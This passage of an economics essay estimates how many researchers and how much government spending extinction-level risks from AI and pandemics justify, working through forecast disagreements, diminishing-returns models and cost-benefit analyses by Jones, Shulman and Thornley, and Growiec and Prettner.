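AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but extinction is an extremely unusual one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the open problem is how far that skill carries over to unusual questions.

### What the disagreement does to the workforce

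The table puts estimates of AI risk into the earlier worked example, with the other inputs unchanged. It spreads each long-range estimate evenly over the decades it covers, as Shulman and Thornley do with Ord's figures. It also counts every outcome as the death of all 8 billion people, although some of the estimates include permanent disempowerment.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Chance per decade | Best workforce |
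|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 study | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.016% | 6,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.049% | 19,000 |
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 150,000 |
| Ord | 10% in a century | 1.05% | 403,000 |
| Concerned group, 2023 study | 20% by 2100 | 2.9% | 1.1 million |
| Hubinger | over 10% in a decade | over 10% | over 3.8 million |

The largest answer is more than 600 times the smallest. But if 1,000 people already work on the risk, the next recruit is worth the cost whenever the chance per decade exceeds 0.0026%, and even the sceptics' figure is six times that. With these inputs, everyone in the table should agree to hire and disagree only about when to stop. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about government spending, which can often be justified by showing only that a risk exceeds some low value.

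That agreement depends on logarithmic returns, under which the first few workers achieve a great deal. In Jones's model, the first dollar removes only a limited amount of risk. At the baseline values, halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% cuts the best level of spending almost proportionally, from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%. But setting spending to zero in Jones's equation gives a risk threshold of about 0.25%, below which it is best to spend nothing. The superforecasters' figure is below that threshold and the specialists' is above it, so in this model the first implies spending nothing and the second implies spending something.

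### Mean or median

One person can also give credence to very different probabilities. Suppose a minister has 10% credence that a risk is 1% and 90% credence that it is 0.001%. The mean, 0.1009%, implies about 38,800 researchers, while the median, 0.001%, implies 385.

The mean is the right summary for this minister because it is the probability of the event. It combines a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 1% with a small contribution from the case where it is 0.001%. The benefit of each doubling is proportional to *p*, so its expected value depends only on the mean. Hiring 38,800 people instead of 385 costs about $115 billion over the decade. If the risk is 0.001%, the extra hiring averts 5,300 expected deaths at about $22 million each, which is poor value. If the risk is 1%, it averts 5.3 million at about $22,000 each. Weighted by the minister's credences, the expected number of deaths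 averted is about 537,000.

The median ignores how bad the less likely case is. It can also change sharply after a small shift in credence. If the credence in the 1% estimate rose from 49% to 51%, the median would rise a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, while the mean would rise only from 0.49% to 0.51%.

If tractability differs between the two cases, the formula needs the mean of the product of *p* and *f*. A risk of 1% might be that high precisely because research can do little about it. If a doubling removed only 0.1% of the risk in that case, and still 1% in the other, the best workforce would fall from 38,800 to about 4,200.

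The case for the mean is weaker when the estimates come from a group. If 99 people answer 0.001% and one answers 50%, the mean is 0.5%, which would mean 193,000 researchers. Without that one person, the number falls to 385. The outlier may know something, but may also have misread the question or wanted to make a point. A few such answers barely change a median, and medians have a good record on ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

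Some forecasters use the geometric mean as a compromise, multiplying *n* estimates together and taking the *n*th root. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used it to combine its members' estimates for a third world war (10%, 10%, 40% and 12%) into 15%, where the ordinary mean would be 18%. Weighted by the minister's credences, the geometric mean is 0.002%, which gives about 770 researchers and is much closer to the median.

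A better approach is to decide how much weight each view deserves and then take the mean. If the person who said 50% was probably careless, that answer should get much less than a hundredth of the weight, but it should get zero only if there is no chance that it is right. This does move the dispute from the probabilities to the weights, as critics can fairly object, and the weight on the high figure becomes the number most worth arguing about. In the minister's case, changing the low figure from 0.001% to zero barely affects the answer, while halving the weight on the 1% figure halves the workforce to 19,600.

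### Paying to find out

A researcher can be worth hiring just to find out how large the risk is, even if the work removes none of it. If the minister could learn which figure was true before hiring anyone, the best workforce would be 385,000 for the higher figure and 385 for the lower. The expected number of people hired would still be 38,800, so the expected wage bill would be the same, but far more people would be at work if the risk were high. That would avert about 260,000 more expected deaths, worth $260 billion at $1 million per life.

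Research with only a 1% chance of settling the question would therefore be worth $2.6 billion, enough to employ about 8,700 people for a year. Asteroid surveys are the standard example, since much of what they have found is that particular asteroids will miss Earth.

Information has this value only if it arrives in time and changes what somebody does, and hiring more researchers may not produce it. Over eight weeks, the participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their beliefs about AI the most. Neither side changed its views much, which suggests that existing arguments, at least, won't settle the disagreement. New evidence about how advanced systems behave might do more, but nobody knows how many researchers it would take to produce it.

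### The incentive to exaggerate

The people best placed to estimate a risk are often those whose jobs depend on it being taken seriously. When researchers report a large danger, their field attracts money and recruits, which they can use to report more danger. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because people who conclude that a risk is negligible tend to work on something else, so those who stay and become experts are the ones who found it alarming.

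There is some evidence of such selection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* discloses that the concerned group in the 2023 study consisted of specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the 2023 survey question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

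Specialists may also overestimate how fast their own field will progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture by 2024 than superforecasters did, and both groups were too optimistic. The same tendency helped the specialists' accuracy on AI, where progress was fast.

Some people also have incentives to understate the risk. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey study or build AI, and stricter regulation could make their work harder, yet half of them gave 5% or more. Companies that sell AI have a reason to play down its dangers, although Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction also serves the industry as hype. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Giving up his job is some evidence that he believes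 this, though he could still be wrong.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not their main concern. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 5% median, since someone who gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance may still worry more about harms that are nearly certain.

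Language models given the 2023 survey question answer 10%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Although the models have no careers to protect, their answer isn't an independent check, because they learned from text that people wrote, including the arguments of those who are most worried.

Superforecasters have less at stake, because few of them would gain a job from a high estimate. If exaggeration explained the entire gap between them and the specialists in the 2022 tournament, correcting for it would cut the best workforce size in the table from 150,000 to 19,000, which is still a large field. A funder who suspects exaggeration can pay people outside the field to estimate the risk, on terms that don't penalize a low estimate.

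## How quickly extra researchers add less

All the workforce figures so far assume logarithmic returns, under which a field's second thousand researchers achieve as much as the next two thousand. The best workforce is smaller if the value of extra work falls faster than this, and can be many times larger if it falls more slowly.

### Why later recruits achieve less

People tend to solve the easiest problems first. The first safety officer at a laboratory can require gloves, locked freezers and a list of who holds the keys, while the tenth has to look for faults that the first nine missed.

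Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Suppose a problem has ten promising approaches, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. Ten researchers will cover about 6.5 of the approaches on average. The eleventh has a 35% chance of picking one that nobody has tried, and the twenty-first has a 12% chance. If the first ten had coordinated, they would have covered all ten approaches, but the eleventh would have had nothing new to try. Coordination therefore helps a field achieve more, but it doesn't necessarily make the next recruit more valuable. Some duplication is useful, because a second team may succeed where the first made a mistake.

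Later recruits may also be less suited to the work. The share of the American labour force employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who move to other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to choosing other work are less able than average. Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education, which brought in students who would not have gone before.

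Patent records support the same conclusion. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s with those who received theirs in the 1980s. The later group's patents received about 43% fewer citations, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able.

These findings cover research as a whole. A field of 1,000 people could grow tenfold by recruiting from the world's millions of scientists without lowering the general standard of research. But it might run short of people who know the subject or care about it, since they probably joined first.

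### A field as a collection of problems

The earlier sections used Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's companion model treats a field as many separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. In this model, difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems take between 10 and 100 days as between 100 and 1,000. Hard and easy problems are equally valuable on average, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

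If researchers solve the problems in order of difficulty, they move from those that take 10 to 100 days to those that take 100 to 1,000. The second group requires about ten times as much work and has roughly the same total benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds roughly as much benefit as the one before, and the same is true of each doubling. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

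Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns to research in two extreme cases. In the first, researchers know the difficulty and benefit of every problem, so they start with those that offer the most benefit per day of work. In the second, they know neither and might work on all the problems in parallel, though the logarithmic fit is worse here. Real fields lie somewhere between these extremes.

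To see how much worse, Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units. The table extends the simulation to other levels of effort and adds the case where researchers solve the easiest problems first.

| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
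|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort solves another 13 or 14. When they work in parallel, they have solved fewer problems at every stage, but the gain from successive doublings rises from 17 to 20 to 23. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. The fall is smaller because fewer problems remain, so each one gets more of the researchers' effort. With 200 problems instead of 100, about three-quarters are still unsolved at 2,000 units, and the factor is 1.9.

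Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower decline describes many real fields, because the number of open questions usually grows as people do more work. A possible exception is the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians worked through a fixed class of objects.

The other assumptions may matter more. Returns fall faster than logarithmically if the easiest problems are also the most valuable, and more slowly if most of the benefit comes from solving the hard ones. If one discovery would remove most of the danger from AI, researchers would achieve little before or after making it, so the field's results would not follow a smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model for such cases, which can still give logarithmic returns, but only as an average over the possible dates of the discovery.

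### What the history of research shows

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 from the historical record, in which first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. If resources double every 15 years, for example, each doubling brings the same number of discoveries. Cotton-Barratt gives the further example of drug research, where American regulators have approved a roughly constant number of new drugs a year despite exponentially rising spending. That pattern could have other causes, such as stricter approval rules.

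Where progress is measurable, the law can be used to estimate the value of doubling total resources. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then adds about 0.6 months. Doubling them takes 23 such increases, so it adds about 14 months. Nobody can make this estimate for engineered pandemics, because there is no yearly record of how much of the risk researchers have removed.

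Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing each discipline's total number of people with its number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic pattern held except in the early phases, when the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of the total. Under a square-root law, each extra person still adds less than the last, but each doubling of researchers adds 41% more than the previous doubling. If the fields that study engineered pandemics and AI takeover are still in that early phase, the logarithmic formula understates what their next few doublings would achieve.

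This evidence warrants some caution. The relation between workforce and results fluctuated a great deal, and Cotton-Barratt notes that a count of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. Wagner-Döbler also found constant or increasing returns when counting new formulas, theorems and axioms, so how quickly returns diminish depends on the measure used.

The best-known modern evidence comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, with similar declines in research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. This is consistent with logarithmic returns. If each doubling of total effort brings a similar number of advances, and each advance multiplies chip density by a similar factor, then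 steady growth in density requires exponentially growing effort. Productivity per researcher can therefore fall sharply while each doubling of effort remains as valuable as the last.

Later work disputes how much of the decline comes from ideas becoming scarcer. In a newer version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu attribute half of the decline to the fall in average ability. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, but that the firms' growth after accounting for their patents had fallen. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), found that extra research spending by manufacturers raised productivity more in recent decades than in the 1970s. It concluded that rivalry between firms had increased and research was going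 out of date faster.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can file more of them without having better ideas. Even so, these studies make it harder to read Bloom and colleagues' figures as proof that discoveries are running out. The explanation for those figures also affects whom to hire. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, points out that adding researchers is the right remedy if the main constraint is lower gains per researcher, but perhaps not if it is something else. A biosecurity group might find a good new way each year to screen orders for dangerous DNA and still prevent nothing because no company adopts any of them. The group would then gain more from hiring someone who can persuade companies than from hiring another scientist.

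None of these studies measured work on catastrophic risks. They support the view that returns diminish in most established fields, and they make logarithmic returns a reasonable default, though the true curve could be somewhat steeper or shallower.

### What a different curve does to the best workforce

Economists often describe such curves with a power law, in which the value of the next recruit falls in proportion to the size of the field raised to some exponent η (eta). Let *v*₀ be the value of the next recruit at the present workforce *N*₀. Then

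$$\text{value of the next recruit} = v_0\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\eta}$$

With η equal to 1, doubling the field halves the value of the next recruit, which is the logarithmic case. Wagner-Döbler's square-root law corresponds to an η of 0.5. Setting the value equal to the cost of a researcher, *c*, gives the best workforce:

$$N^* = N_0\left(\frac{v_0}{c}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

In the earlier example, 1,000 people worked on a risk with a 1% chance of killing everyone. A researcher cost $3 million over ten years, and the next recruit was worth $1.15 billion, about 385 times the cost. The table keeps those figures and changes only η.

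| η | Value of the next recruit after one doubling | Best workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of its former value | 1.3 million |
| 0.75 | 59% | 2.8 million |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 385,000 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 53,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 19,600 |

The top row has a smaller number than the one below it because the formula fails there. It gives 148 million people, but if returns diminished that slowly, 1.3 million would remove the whole risk. A square-root law can therefore hold for the first few doublings of a young field, but not for much longer.

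There are few real estimates of η. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in a 2021 model of grants by GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health. With that figure, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. Such a slow decline is plausible for a charity that can repeat a proven programme in another district, but less plausible for research, because making the same discovery twice has no benefit.

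The exponent η also determines how much an error in the probability estimate changes the recommended workforce. Overstating the probability tenfold makes the workforce ten times too large under logarithmic returns (η = 1), about three times too large if η is 2, and more than 20 times too large if η is 0.75.

The faster the value of an extra researcher declines, the more evenly a fixed number of researchers should be divided between risks. Suppose 1,000 researchers are available for two risks, and an extra researcher would achieve twice as much on risk A as on risk B if both had the same number of people. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), the best split is 667 people on A and 333 on B. The split is 586 to 414 if η is 2, and 800 to 200 if η is 0.5.

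### Teams that are too small

In a small research group, an extra researcher can add more than the previous one did. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three scientific fields and found increasing returns over part of the range of group sizes. At least some of the groups would have benefited from growing.

That result is about groups, and fields can behave differently. If 100 people work on a risk in 50 pairs, and groups of ten are more productive, the field can improve by merging the pairs without hiring anyone. Once the groups are a good size, each additional group can still add less to the field than the one before.

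Judging each recruit separately is misleading when a project has a minimum size, as with the survey telescope described earlier, which needs 60 staff. The first 59 appear to achieve nothing, so a funder who judged them one at a time would never begin. The funder should compare the cost of all 60 with the value of the survey, allowing for the chance that some posts stay empty.

### Work that takes time however many people do it

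Some work has stages that researchers must finish in order. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. A larger crew can build each storey faster but cannot build them all at once.

Suppose a safety project has two years of steps that people must take in sequence, plus 80 researcher-years of work that they can divide freely. With *N* researchers, the project takes 2 + 80/*N* years.

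| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 40 | 4 |
| 80 | 3 |

The first ten extra researchers save four years, while the last 40 save one. A funder who needs the result in three years must hire 80 people, but one who starts a year earlier needs only 40. No number of researchers can meet an 18-month deadline.

This is a reason to start early, but Ord is less certain of it than of the other considerations, because examples from business suggest delays of a couple of years at most. Ord weighs it against what the essay calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to know which work will help. Somebody might spend a decade on one method of making AI safe and then learn that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done early could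 be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Early work that enlarges or redirects a field is different, because its benefits accumulate. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people easiest to interest have joined. Ord also accepts some specific research early, to learn whether a risk is credible and to give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. Cotton-Barratt's argument about deadlines, which Ord added after writing the essay, is another reason for early research.

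When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, and Ord expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. That left time to recruit people who would recruit others. If the danger may come within a few years, a new recruiter has less time to produce those hundred hours, and today's researchers know more about the systems they need to make safe. Both changes favour direct work. But nobody knows the date, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work on AI. A field of 1,000 people can put some of them on projects that will produce results within a year and others on work that needs a decade, which a single researcher can't easily do.

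### When a field has little to show

If 100 people have worked on a risk for years without success, the problem may be hard, or they may have had the wrong ideas. A funder therefore can't be sure that the next recruit would achieve little. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) studies how someone should search when they cannot tell these explanations apart.

In Wu's model, a researcher can spend resources to think of a new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so after a random time that is shorter on average if the problem is easy. When the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to try each approach for a fixed time and, if it hasn't succeeded, drop it and never go back.

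Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty changes this. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy. The researcher should work on the first approach for 1.06 units of time. If it hasn't succeeded by then, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. The researcher should then spend the same time on a second approach. If that fails too, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%, and the chance that the first approach is valid goes back up to 43%, because the problem's difficulty is now a more likely explanation for its failure. The researcher should then return to the first approach and divide time between it and the second for a while before starting a third.

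The number of approaches worth trying depends on whether a hard problem is soluble or impossible. Wu shows that if it is soluble, the researcher should never stop looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. After enough work on the existing approaches, they become convinced that all of them are flawed. Work on a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so those failures no longer count as evidence of difficulty, and a new approach looks worthwhile again. If a hard problem is impossible, the researcher should eventually stop trying new approaches.

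If a field's researchers have all tried similar things, their poor record is a weak reason for a funder not to expand the field. The formula may undervalue a recruit with a new approach and overvalue one who repeats existing work. But the wait between new approaches should get longer as failures accumulate, so this is not a reason to fund every new idea at once.

Wu also looks at an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur does all the work of thinking of new approaches but gets only part of the reward, so they try too few and spend too long on each. Safety researchers get even less, since they receive almost none of the value of preventing a catastrophe. If they respond in the same way, a larger field may mostly produce more work on familiar ideas. Funders could counter this by rewarding people who try new approaches, even if the approaches fail.

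### Small fields and very large stakes

Diminishing returns strengthen the case for working on risks that few people study, especially when returns fall steeply. Suppose two risks have the same returns curve and stakes, but one has 100 researchers and the other has 1,000. Under logarithmic returns (η = 1), the next recruit achieves ten times as much in the smaller field. The advantage is about threefold if η is 0.5 and a hundredfold if η is 2. It disappears once the smaller field has grown to 1,000 people, so a field that deserves priority this year may not deserve it in five years.

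The same curves limit how many researchers enormous stakes can justify. Somebody who counts future generations might value preventing extinction a thousand times more than the worked example did. Under logarithmic returns, the best workforce also rises a thousandfold, to 385 million, far more than all the scientists in the world. If η is 2, it rises only about 32-fold, from 19,600 to 620,000. Even under logarithmic returns, the rising cost of researchers would stop the field growing long before it reached 385 million.

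## What cost-benefit analysis says a government should spend

The US Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life to price the deaths that a new safety rule would prevent. This value is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, and in the United States it is about $10 million. The same value can be used to set a budget for reducing a catastrophic risk, and dividing that budget by the cost of a researcher gives another estimate of how many to employ.

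Economists get the $10 million from how people value small risks. As Shulman and Thornley explain, they ask people what they would pay to cut their chance of dying this year by about one in 10,000, or look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If people would pay $1,000 each on average, 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A 1% risk is 100 times larger than one in 10,000, so Jones values its removal at $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

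This scaling can't continue indefinitely. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, so $100,000 is probably somewhat too high even for a 1% risk. Boslough (2019) objects more broadly that people value lives so differently that nobody can price them objectively. But a government that refuses to name a price still implies one whenever it funds one safety programme and rejects another.

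Scholars applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction well before the current debate about AI. Richard Posner, an American judge, did so in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, and Matheny (2007) applied it to asteroids in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny concluded that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation anyway.

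The astronomer Martin Rees suggested spending $1 billion a year, multiplying probability by consequences as an insurer would. Boslough reconstructs the calculation by assuming that an impact every few million years kills a billion people, valued at several million dollars each, and costs a decade of world GDP. For example, with $3 million a life and one impact every four million years, the total is $1 billion a year. This is the expected yearly loss, so it is the most anyone should pay each year to remove the whole risk. The right amount also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

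### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

In the model, people face a single extinction risk at the end of a period, which lasts ten years at baseline. They divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best division, the last dollar does as much good in either use, which Jones rearranges as

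$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \varepsilon \times p \times v$$

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk and *p* is the risk. The value of a person's remaining life, *v*, is about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, *s* is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

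This is similar to the workforce formula, which also multiplies the risk, the loss and the effectiveness of extra work. With an elasticity of 0.01, doubling the effort removes about 0.7% of the risk, close to the 1% in the earlier worked example.

For the full model, Jones assumes that the risk falls exponentially with spending, *x*:

$$p(x) = (1-\varphi)\,p_0 + \varphi\,p_0\,e^{-ax}$$

The risk is *p*₀ if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and *a* is the effectiveness of spending. At baseline the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second would cut it to 0.625%, but no amount could bring it below 0.5%.

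| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% | 0.78% |
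| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best amount to spend is lower than the baseline if money is much less effective at reducing the risk, because it isn't worth spending so much for little benefit. It is also lower if money is much more effective, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk that can be removed.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

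These percentages depend on the inputs Jones chose. Nobody has measured the fraction of AI risk that money can remove, or how much spending a year's GDP would achieve. Jones made every removable fraction from zero to one equally likely, and did much the same for effectiveness. Someone who doubts that research could remove even a tenth of the risk would choose a different range and get far more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero. Running the model 10 million times shows how the answer varies with the inputs, but adds no evidence about which inputs are right.

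### Why a small risk can get nothing

Below Jones's threshold of about 0.25%, the best spending is zero because even the first dollar averts less than a dollar of expected loss. The first dollar averts about $4.20 when the risk is 1%, but only 42 cents when the risk is 0.1%. Later dollars achieve less than the first, so at 0.1% none are worth spending.

With logarithmic returns, the optimal number of researchers is never zero, because the value of the next recruit rises without limit as the field shrinks. The workforce formula gave 38 people even for a risk of one in a million. So for low-probability risks, the choice of curve can determine whether anyone should work on the problem at all. Little evidence is available to guide that choice, because it depends on what the first few people in a field would achieve. The logarithmic curve certainly exaggerates their value at some point, while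 the exponential curve leaves out the cheap and very effective measures that a neglected field may offer.

The cost of reducing the risk matters as much as its probability. In Jones's baseline, removing half of the removable risk costs a year's GDP, which is over $31 trillion in the United States. Astronomers tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide for about $600 million, or one fifty-thousandth of that amount, according to *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021). Spending on a risk far less likely than an AI catastrophe can therefore still pass the cost-benefit test if reducing that risk is cheap enough.

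### Ten years of costs

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with its starting assumption that removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. That spending removes about a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000, so it costs about four times what it is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but measures spending as a share of ten years' income. This overstates the benefits tenfold relative to the costs. In consistent units, the first dollar spent at baseline averts 42 cents of expected loss instead of $4.20, so the best spending is zero. The risk at which spending becomes worthwhile rises from about 0.25% to 2.4%, above Ord's estimate of 1.05% for AI in the coming decade. The model still gives 15.8% of GDP, but for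 a risk of 10%. Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero.

A result from information security supports this reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. If the removable loss falls exponentially with spending, and the first dollar averts *k* dollars of it, the best spending is ln(*k*)/*k* of that loss. This fraction is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%. At Jones's baseline, the removable loss is $50,000 a person, so the best spending over the decade can't exceed about $18,000 a person.

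In the published version of the paper, Jones kept the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. The corrected model doesn't support that for a 1% risk, but a smaller budget may still be justified. Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.01 at every level of spending. Multiplying it by a 1% risk and a $10 million value of life gives $1,000 a person over the decade, or $100 a year. For 330 million Americans, that is $33 billion a year, about a tenth of 1% of GDP. With the exponential curve, the justified budget is zero for the same risk and value of life. Nobody has the data to tell which curve is closer to the truth, so the model alone cannot settle whether a government should spend $33 billion a year or nothing on a risk of this size.

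### A package that a government could buy

Shulman and Thornley avoid choosing a curve by assessing one package of measures. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, safeguards against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

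Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying in one is at least 55%. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

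The result depends mainly on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend this figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that might, for all anyone knows, be ours. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. This figure is a judgement, but the package would still break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85% per decade that they derive from Ord's estimates. Their own best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits over five times the costs.

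The pandemic measures have firmer support, because they would pay for themselves even if they never prevented a global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley think that cutting the yearly chance by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, is easily achievable. That cut would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Spending on AI safety has no record of past disasters to support it in the same way.

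Other countries would also benefit, so a group of governments could justify measures that none of them would fund alone. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the programme would be too expensive for the United States alone but good value if allies paid half.

### The price of complete safety

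In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a government that must choose between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI system that might raise growth to 30% but might also kill everyone at once. With their preferred inputs, the government should accept the AI system only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If extra consumption loses its value more slowly as people get richer, it should accept a chance of up to 45%.

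The result also depends on the level of consumption at which the model counts life as no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times that level, so people already have nearly all the wellbeing that consumption can give them, and faster growth is hardly worth any risk. If consumption started at 100 times that level, the acceptable chance of extinction would be about 6% instead of 0.28%.

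Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk. Even with the assumption that favours growth, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, their consumption would return to its starting level after about seven years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But 87.5% is the most people would pay for complete safety, which nobody can provide. A programme that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less, and a government would need to know which programmes achieve that much before it could set a budget. The calculation is evidence of how much is at stake, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how effective research is.

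### Several catastrophes at once

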